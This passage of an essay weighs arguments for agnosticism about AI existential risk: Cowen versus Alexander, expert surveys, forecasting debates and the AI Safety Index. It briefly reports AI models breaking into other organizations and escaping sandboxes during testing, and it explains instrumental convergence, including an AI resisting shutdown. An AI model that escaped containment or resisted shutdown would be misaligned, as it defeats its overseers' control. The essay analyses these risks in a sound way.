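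2. AI is a technology of the same magnitude.
3. Nobody can therefore predict AI's effects beyond the short term, and every specific scenario is "pretty unlikely."
4. Detailed arguments for catastrophe are therefore weak evidence. They also have a bias, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future that holds together, so people who keep arguing become more pessimistic.
5. People should be radically agnostic about existential risk, and shouldn't debate it on the terms of those who predict it.
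6. The stability of recent decades is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so standing still isn't an option.
7. AI offers immense benefits, China may take the lead if Americans wait, and international cooperation isn't available.
8. So "we should take the plunge."

The first five steps are about knowledge and the last three are about action. Between the fifth step and the eighth, Cowen answers an imagined critic who asks whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. His answer, the sixth step, is that people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, so they should ask whether they will at least get something in return. He also wanted work on alignment to continue, and had funded some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures.

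### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 percent, replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason from "we have literally no idea how it could go" to "it'll be fine." People who have no idea have no more reason to expect a good outcome than a bad one.

Alexander tries three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument. The first is that things rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence people should assume AI won't. In reply, he asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, but few people would find its lack of precedent reassuring. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1 percent. But inventing more harmless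 stories about the aliens wouldn't make the ship safer. The third is that a danger nobody has proved should count as zero. Alexander compares this to doctors who, early in the coronavirus pandemic, took the absence of studies on human transmission as a reason to relax.

Another problem with Cowen's third step is that extinction isn't a specific scenario. Suppose AI could kill everyone in 100 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 0.3 percent chance. Each is "pretty unlikely," but the chance of extinction is 30 percent. Cowen's premise is therefore compatible with Alexander's estimate.

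Alexander makes a mistake of his own when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic," should give it a probability of 50 percent. If bloxors might be greeblic or either of two other things, and nobody knows which, giving each possibility 50 percent adds up to 150 percent. Ignorance alone doesn't justify 50 percent, or 1 percent, because the figure depends on how a person divides up the possibilities, as Alexander himself had pointed out about the starship.

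Cowen replied within days on Marginal Revolution, in *Thursday assorted links* (2023), calling Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation." He complained that Alexander had ignored his points that AI is coming anyway and that China matters. That complaint is fair, since Alexander's version leaves out most of steps six and seven.

Cowen also said that Alexander had not considered Knightian uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, as at a roulette table, from uncertainty, where they don't. If AI's future is uncertain in Knight's sense, Alexander is wrong to demand a number. But Cowen had already called every scenario unlikely and extinction a "distant possibility." Those are rough estimates of the odds, and he can't consistently give them if he thinks the odds are unknowable.

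### A defense from Hume

Some of Cowen's defenders appeal to the philosopher David Hume, who held that people learn about cause and effect only from experience. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so on this view nobody can work out how one would behave by reasoning alone. Hume also wrote a long history of England in which events that look like one person's doing depend on many circumstances. In his essay "Of Commerce" he warned that a man deliberating about a particular affair "never ought to draw his arguments too fine," because something is sure to upset a long chain of consequences. Cowen makes much the same point when he jokes about a "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories."

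The arithmetic partly supports them. If an argument has nine independent steps and each is 90 percent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 39 percent. A long argument therefore deserves much less confidence than any of its steps. But 39 percent is a frightening probability of extinction, and if the argument fails, catastrophe could still happen in some other way.

Hume's principle also applies to optimists, because nobody has observed people controlling a superintelligence either. Someone who is very unsure about AI can't also be sure that the danger is negligible, because her uncertainty sets a minimum for her estimate of the risk. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that later evidence will justify putting the risk at 5 percent or more, her estimate today must be at least 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent.

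Above all, an empiricist has to look at the evidence. In March 2023 people had little experience with highly capable AI. By late 2026 Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations during testing, and OpenAI's had escaped from sandboxes. These incidents are the sort of evidence Hume thought people should learn from, though they don't show what a superintelligence would do. His philosophy is a good reason to distrust theorizing about AI without evidence, but it also counts against relying on the history of printing without studying AI.

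### Rejecting an argument unread

A physicist can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without reading it, because the conservation of energy rules out every such machine. Her disbelief rests on inquiry into that law, even though she hasn't studied the design. A general argument about prediction could ground agnosticism about AI in the same way, if it applied to AI as well as the conservation of energy applies to the machine.

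For that, AI would first have to belong clearly to the reference class, the group of past cases that Cowen uses to judge it. But AI fits more than one class. Alexander points out that none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has wiped out humanity, while a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times. His second class is questionable, since a species that gradually evolves into another hasn't really been wiped out by it. Still, the two classes show how much a judgment about AI depends on which past cases it is compared with.

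Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where it has happened *s* times in *n* cases. This gives 1/102, or about 1 percent, for inventions and 13/14, or about 93 percent, for successor species. Someone who is 90 percent sure that AI belongs with the inventions gets 0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 93 percent, which is about 10 percent. Someone who is 99 percent sure gets about 2 percent. To choose between those weights, a person has to ask whether AI is more like a printing press or a rival species, for example whether it pursues goals and resists correction, and the specific arguments that Cowen sets aside are about that question.

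The record of predictions in the class would also have to be uniformly bad. Cowen mentions printing, fire and fossil fuels, but he chose those examples himself. Other long-range predictions have done well. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that burning coal would warm the planet. James Watt, who improved the steam engine, opposed high-pressure steam because he feared explosions, and many boilers did later explode. Both men were reasoning about heat and pressure, so they didn't have to foresee how people would live in an industrial society.

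Some people have also predicted AI itself fairly well. The philosopher Dan Williams, writing as a skeptic in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), notes that those who expect superintelligence soon include people with impressive forecasting records. The historical record also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to write about it.

A long run of false alarms isn't enough either. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Alexander's example of a security guard who hears noises at night and always concludes that it's the wind. If the guard hears one noise a night and robbers come once in ten years, he is right about 3,649 noises out of 3,650 but useless as a guard. Someone who dismisses every prediction of doom because earlier ones were wrong will have a similarly excellent record until one of them is right.

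Finally, whatever made past predictions fail would have to apply to this one. The effects of printing were hard to foresee because they depended on what millions of people would choose to print and believe. The same difficulty applies to predictions about jobs, wars and governments after AI, but much less to claims about how a training method affects a model, which researchers can test now. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger as saying, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Hubinger was describing the current state of his own field, and the difficulty of predicting the effects of printing is not evidence for or against his claim.

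Even a perfect version of Cowen's argument would support a weaker conclusion than the physicist's. The conservation of energy shows that the machine won't work, whereas the unpredictability of history shows at most that arguments for catastrophe aren't evidence either way. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely whether or not a claim is true leaves the claim's probability unchanged. A reader who began with a 10 percent probability of catastrophe should therefore keep it, as should one who began with 0.1 percent.

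A general argument can therefore ground agnosticism for someone who hasn't studied the specific arguments, but only about the questions it covers. A historian of technology who answers "can't say" when asked what AI will have done to society by 2100 is a grounded agnostic, even if she has read nothing about alignment. If the question is whether people can keep control of AI much more capable than themselves, her knowledge of history is a reason to distrust confident predictions on both sides, but she can learn little from it about known methods of control. She would have to look into those, or rely on someone who has.

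### From not knowing to carrying on

The steps about action depend heavily on predictions. Cowen predicts that AI will bring immense benefits, that China will catch up if America waits, and that governments won't cooperate. In his third step, he says nobody can make medium-term predictions like these about a radical technology and the politics around it. Daily Nous (2023), a philosophy news site, read him as asking for humility from anyone who makes broad judgments about whether the changes from AI are good or bad. If that reading is right, he didn't follow his own advice when he wrote that the good from AI "will considerably outweigh the bad."

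Cowen could defend his optimism by saying that he allows for short-term prediction and that some benefits of AI are already visible. That is a good reason to use today's AI, but not to build superintelligence. He could also say that major technologies have usually been good for people, so this one probably will be too. But then he is treating AI as a typical technology whose effects he can estimate from past cases, and he is no longer radically uncertain. He would also have to explain why AI should be grouped with past inventions.

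Cowen's sixth step is more convincing. The world of 2023 was going to change with or without more AI, and a fair comparison has to include the dangers of waiting. But AI development can go faster or slower, and people who can't stop it can still ask for safety checks before it proceeds. Cowen also recommended Leopold Aschenbrenner's writing on the day he answered Alexander. A week later Aschenbrenner, a young researcher, published *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023), which argued that neither "lockdown forever" nor "let 'er rip" was a productive response.

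Cowen has an answer to this too. He told Alexander that people can't make AI safer until they see more progress, and the next month he added that without progress there would be no real interest in safety. He has a point, since Anthropic's experiments on cheating and hidden objectives needed fairly capable models. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss similar arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), under the heading "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry," and object that people can sometimes prepare for things that are hard to predict. Progress shows researchers what can go wrong, but they also need time to fix it before the next model arrives.

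If nobody knows how either option would turn out, ignorance isn't a reason to prefer moving ahead quickly. Extinction is irreversible, which favors going slowly, but a lost lead over China may be hard to recover, which favors speed. Cowen's policy therefore depends mainly on his beliefs about China and international cooperation, which he could defend without mentioning the printing press.

### What has changed since 2023

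In April 2023, in a blog post titled *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), Cowen said he might be persuaded by a refereed paper in a leading journal, with a formal model showing that the risk is fairly high. He listed three papers he had looked at and found "not close to counting." He thought readers should draw some inference from the absence of such a paper, though he added that the absence didn't make the claims wrong. Richard Ngo, who wrote one of the three and then worked on governance at OpenAI, answered in a comment that Marginal Revolution (2023) reprinted. Ngo agreed that alignment researchers hadn't tried hard enough to write formal papers, but doubted that a formal model would shed much light. He wanted to establish the danger as a credible hypothesis, which would justify research whether people put the risk at 10 percent or 90.

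Cowen's request for a formal model is hard to reconcile with his third step. If nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects, a formal model can't predict them either, so he has no reason to ask for one. If a good model could change his mind, the future isn't as unpredictable as he said. The second reading is kinder to him and probably closer to what he thinks, since he has sometimes engaged with specific arguments. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) reports that he commented on a paper arguing that natural selection favors AIs over people, and said he couldn't see why its author found the argument so strong.

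He repeated the challenge on the podcast EconTalk that May, asking for an "actual mathematical model," according to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*. According to the episode's description, which Cowen (2023) posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also thought people worried about AI risk were too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk.

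New AI systems did change his view of what AI can do. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), by July 2025 he was saying that artificial general intelligence already existed by the original definition, and that slow human institutions would limit its economic effects. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked the first claim in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, arguing that language models do well on problems close to their training data but often fail on slightly different ones.

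Cowen has also become quite specific about the economy. When Citrini Research imagined AI pushing unemployment above 10 percent and causing a financial crisis by 2028, he called the scenario "incorrect right off the bat," according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). In a talk described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he predicted that AI would raise annual growth from about 2 percent to about 2.5, without mass unemployment. Over 30 years, that would make the economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be. A radical agnostic about AI's medium-term effects couldn't make this forecast, though it may be a good one.

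In July 2026 Cowen signed "We Must Act Now," a statement on AI and the economy. More than 200 people signed it at first, and nearly 2,000 had signed within days, according to Axios's *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Cowen can consistently sign this and forecast 2.5 percent growth if he regards the larger change as possible but less likely. People normally treat uncertain outcomes this way, and he could treat extinction the same way.

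The economist John Cochrane objected on a Cato Institute podcast that the statement's supporters admit they don't know what AI will do but want to steer it anyway. Alexander had made the reverse complaint about Cowen, who argued in 2023 that we should go ahead with AI because we can't know what it will do. In the statement Cowen signed in 2026, that ignorance is a reason for guardrails instead. Each argument needs further premises about what the policy would achieve.

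Cowen still asks people worried about extinction from AI for better evidence, but he now asks for a different kind. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that in September 2026 Cowen was challenging them to make predictions that people could invest in. Yglesias answered that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, such as "buy Nvidia."

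Markets are a poor test of this danger. Suppose an investor expects a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade and thinks stocks will triple otherwise. If she bets against the market, she loses money in the 90 percent of cases where people survive, and in the other 10 percent she is dead and can't collect. Cowen's test works better for dangers that investors would notice well in advance, because prices would then fall while investors could still collect.

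### The five marks

Cowen does only moderately well on precision. He is clear that he means existential risk, but he moves between saying nobody can foresee the outcome and saying extinction is unlikely. He also doesn't separate the questions of what AI will do to society and whether people can control it.

Cowen's historical examples count strongly against anyone who claims to know in detail how the next century will go, so he meets the second mark on that question. They are weak evidence about long-run controllability.

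On the third mark, Cowen has answered more opponents than his advice against "arguing back" suggests, including Alexander and the critic with the plane. But he chose not to answer the main arguments that AI might escape control, and the bias he describes doesn't excuse this. If long arguments make people too pessimistic, a reader can still read them and then lower her estimate of the risk somewhat. Economists who admire growth may be biased in the other direction, but that isn't a reason to ignore them either.

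Cowen does better than most commentators on the fourth mark, because he named the kind of paper he wanted and where he wanted to see it. He would do better still if he said what result in such a paper would change his mind, and by how much.

Cowen acted as if the danger were possible when he funded alignment research, but his call to take the plunge fits his confidence in AI's benefits better than it fits agnosticism. The mathematician Timothy Gowers drew a different conclusion from not knowing. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. He had thought much less about the subject than about climate change, and decided it was time to start.

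## What surveys and structured debates show about uninformed and informed disagreement

If almost everyone who studied the arguments about AI risk, as Gowers has started to do, reached the same conclusion, whether worry or reassurance, then anyone still undecided would probably not have studied them. But if careful people still disagree widely after studying them for weeks, a person can be undecided, or unworried, after a thorough inquiry. Researchers have gathered evidence on this by asking AI experts which ideas they know and by having people who disagree about the risk argue with one another.

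### Do the unworried know the arguments?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 percent responded. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship program where Field did the project.

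Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well." One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goal is. For example, an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't prove theorems while it is off, and to acquire more computers, because it could prove more theorems with them. This is one of the main arguments that advanced AI could be hard to control.

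Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The paper's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Fifty-eight percent had at most heard of scalable oversight, which covers methods of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors.

People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that skepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

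The evidence for that is thin. A correlation of −0.23 means familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. With 111 respondents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.05 to −0.40. The 15 percent who trusted the off switch despite knowing about scalable oversight were about four people.

A handful of safety researchers could also have produced most of the correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 on average, while academics rated it 3.27. Every average that Field reports for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so there may have been only seven of them. Suppose their familiarity with instrumental convergence averaged 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, everyone else's averaged 1.2, and the standard deviation was 1.3. These figures are invented but plausible, and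 the gap between the two groups would by itself give a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone's opinion within either group.

People may also read more because they are already worried. For example, 1,000 researchers might read a short summary of the case for worry, and half of them might find it convincing. If 40 percent of the convinced then read further, but only 10 percent of the unconvinced do, 250 people will have read further, 200 of them worried. In a survey, 80 percent of the well-read would then be worried, compared with 40 percent of the others, even though the extra reading changed nobody's mind.

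People can also know an argument without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 43 percent of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a standard machine learning idea that means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Many of them have surely trained models this way without using the name. Similarly, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but 63 percent barely knew the term "instrumental convergence," so some respondents must have accepted the idea while barely knowing the term for it.

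A person can also know all four of Field's safety terms without having read a good objection to the arguments behind them. The survey measured familiarity with terms used by people who are mostly worried, so it can't show whether worried people have studied the case against their view.

Field's survey, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, supports the narrower conclusion that experts in building AI have not necessarily studied whether people can control it. A journalist who reports that "AI experts don't know" should find out whether those experts have worked on that question.

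### An hour of argument

Field also tested whether reading changes minds. The survey software gave each respondent one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and one by Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and all four passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Each passage also took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment is a weak test of whether studying the subject changes minds.

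A public event of about an hour at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after a talk by Soares, a discussion in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote the book the talk was based on, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

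| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what we would expect from the weight of evidence. The newcomers were like the engineer who had seen no trials of the shutdown procedure, so a little new information changed their views a lot. Most of the people who already knew the arguments heard little that was new, and the drop among experts came from only two people changing their answers.

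Learning the arguments can therefore change minds, at least briefly and in a willing audience. The study had no comparison group, and some newcomers might have moved the other way if a skeptic had given the talk. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, although an hour with one main speaker is a limited inquiry.

The Harvard audience's answers also give a reason to doubt Field's explanation of skepticism, because before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave estimates similar to those of people who hardly knew them. But the audience was unusual in that its median estimate beforehand was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

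### Months of argument

Longer debates have changed fewer minds. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. It brought together experts on those threats and "superforecasters," generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster at 1 percent, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

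Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing clues about the future methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about distant events, where they don't risk the embarrassment of having their forecasts checked. The participants most worried about AI fitted this pattern. Only their long-range forecasts were extreme, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

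*Assessing near-term accuracy* compares the forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so these short-range results haven't shown which side to trust. Both groups underestimated progress in AI.

One explanation for the stalemate was that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other closely enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The results below come from its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and the estimates are medians.

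| | Concerned group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 domain experts | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts |
| Hours spent over eight weeks | 31 | 80 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
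| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| When AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls with members of the other group. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The estimates moved slightly closer together, but many participants didn't attribute their changes to the debate. The skeptics were well informed, having spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and still put the risk at about one-170th of the concerned group's figure.

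The two groups agreed that very capable AI was likely to arrive this century, but they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they shared Cowen's distrust of arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

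Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Answering it was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The skeptics said a real demonstration of this kind would persuade them more than theory would. The sandbox escapes of 2026 provide part of that demonstration, though escaping a test environment doesn't show that an AI can survive outside it.

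The study was a biased test of whether argument changes minds, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly and recruited the skeptics from the earlier tournament, where months of argument had failed to worry them. Someone who had changed their mind in 2022 wouldn't have qualified. Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have changed people's minds more often. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars who had taken part in one reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

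### What panels found in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that, in the early results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come.

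In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 under two scenarios. The estimate is 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

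Two people can therefore agree on both figures and still disagree about the overall risk. Suppose, to simplify, that one of the two scenarios must happen. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25 percent chance should put the risk at 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 percent. Someone who gives it a 75 percent chance should put the risk at 8 percent. Further study of alignment wouldn't resolve their disagreement, which is about the speed of progress.

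Forecasters who saw little danger and those who saw a lot agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a catastrophe on this scale could happen, and others didn't. The survey closed before Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins and before OpenAI's agents escaped, so the estimates may have changed since.

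LEAP also shows how slowly informed opinion moves. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a 10-point scale of technologies, nine months after first answering the same question. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. It found that 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, but a one-point change can be large, since one point separates credit cards from electricity.

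Some of this caution may have been a mistake, since even well-informed people can be slow to revise their expectations. The median expert in the same survey predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could handle tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

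Experts also disagree about which dangers matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from 24 types of AI risk, the three that concerned them most for the period up to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 percent of them chose, only about twice the 12.5 percent expected if everyone had chosen at random.

There is more agreement about what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the most advanced AI development. Like the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier," this result shows support for a precaution but doesn't show how many of the researchers are agnostic.

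None of these surveys included a direct question about whether people can keep control of AI in the long run. A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 covers only part of that question, since people could lose control without mass deaths, or keep control until 2100 and lose it later.

### What persistent disagreement says about inquiry

The adversarial collaboration is good evidence that two people can both inquire seriously into AI risk and still disagree widely. So an auditor can't infer from a speaker's continued disagreement that she has ignored the other side. To meet the third mark of inquiry, she must answer the strongest arguments. Drawing on the collaboration, an auditor could check this by asking her to summarize her opponents' case and asking them whether she got it right.

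An auditor also shouldn't expect an inquirer to have changed her mind. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12 percent can consistently see at most a 1.2 percent chance that she will later put it at 10 percent or more, because a higher chance would push her current estimate above 0.12 percent. An auditor who required a change of mind would therefore fail her for being consistent. She can still meet the fourth mark, as the participants did, by naming a finding that would change her estimate and estimating by how much.

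People who start with different estimates can learn the same things and still disagree, so bias isn't the only explanation for a lack of convergence. Suppose both groups see evidence that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each group should double its odds of a catastrophe. The concerned group's estimate then rises from 20 to 33 percent, and the skeptics' rises from 0.12 to 0.24 percent. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 33, even though both groups have responded correctly.

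*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the premises people disagree on into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. This helps an auditor because different premises call for different kinds of inquiry. People can settle a dispute about what counts as superintelligence by agreeing on a definition, but they need experiments to settle whether a capable AI would resist being shut down.

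### Is disagreement itself a reason for agnosticism?

Ferrari's detectives Brigitte and Diana are equally competent and disagree about whether Mike is a murderer. If each learns what the other thinks, it isn't obvious whether they should join Sarah in suspending judgment. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement. The philosopher David Christensen describes two friends who are equally good at arithmetic and split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so it seems that both should become much less confident until they have checked. Other philosophers reply that if one friend calculated correctly, the other's error doesn't change what the evidence supports.

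*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann: rational people who start with the same prior probabilities, and who have common knowledge of one another's rationality and current estimates, must hold identical estimates. The theorem seems to favor giving way when people share priors, but they seldom do. The two groups in the collaboration plainly didn't, since one began from how slowly the world changes and the other from the fate of less intelligent species. The theorem doesn't show which starting point is better.

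An outsider has a stronger reason to withhold judgment than the participants do, because she has no estimate of her own to defend. But it isn't clear how she should choose a middle estimate, since methods that treat the groups equally can give different answers. The ordinary average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives more influence to very small probabilities, produces about 1.7 percent, roughly a sixth as much.

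Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1.7 or even 10 percent thinks it probably won't happen, so neither answer is agnosticism about whether it will. The disagreement gives a better reason to be agnostic about other questions, such as whether the risk is above 1 percent. After weeks of work on both sides, the concerned group would say yes and the skeptics no. An outsider who has studied their disagreement and can't tell who is right has evidence that the available evidence doesn't settle the question, and Ferrari and Incurvati count that as a ground for agnosticism.

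However, she has to check that the people who disagree are peers. A disagreement between people who have studied a question and people who haven't tells her little, and Field's survey is a reason not to assume that an "AI expert" has studied the question. The number of people on each side can also mislead her. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the collaboration, and others in the same intellectual community recommended the concerned participants, so the participants' eleven estimates may not be independent. The skeptics had also influenced one another. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds.

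A commenter on the institute's summary argued that the result should count against the concerned group's view. The commenter reasoned that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good records of prediction and little to lose by changing their minds, it probably isn't strong enough to overcome the usual presumption against long arguments about the future. This is a reason for the concerned group to lower its estimate somewhat. But superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within a year or two, and they underestimated AI progress along with everyone else. Another commenter pointed out that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, because history can't contain an example of it.

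How well disagreement supports agnosticism also depends on who is relying on it. A commentator who has looked at why these people disagree can cite them to support her "we don't know." A developer has a duty to do original research, and could start with what the skeptics wanted to see, which was whether a real AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Developers have the most capable models to test.

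## The AI Safety Index: an existing audit of developers

Developers owe more inquiry than anyone else, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an audit of what they say and do about controlling AI. The institute, which also published the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, has reviewers grade companies' plans, practices and research output. The reviewers don't grade whether a company's professed uncertainty is grounded, but the institute has collected a lot of evidence that helps answer that question.

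### How the reviewers arrive at a grade

The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

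Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each graded only the domains in their field, on an absolute scale rather than by ranking the companies. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
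|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

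Existential Safety, the domain closest to long-run controllability, has the lowest grades. The institute writes that no company exceeds a C- in this domain, which is true, but the best grade in its table is only a D+.

The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so two reviewers can agree about all the evidence and still give different grades. Suppose both give a company 0 points out of 4 for its strategy, 2 for its internal monitoring, and 4 each for its research and its support of outside researchers. A reviewer who weights the four equally gets 2.5, a C+, while one who gives strategy 70 percent of the weight and the others 10 percent each gets 1.0, a D.

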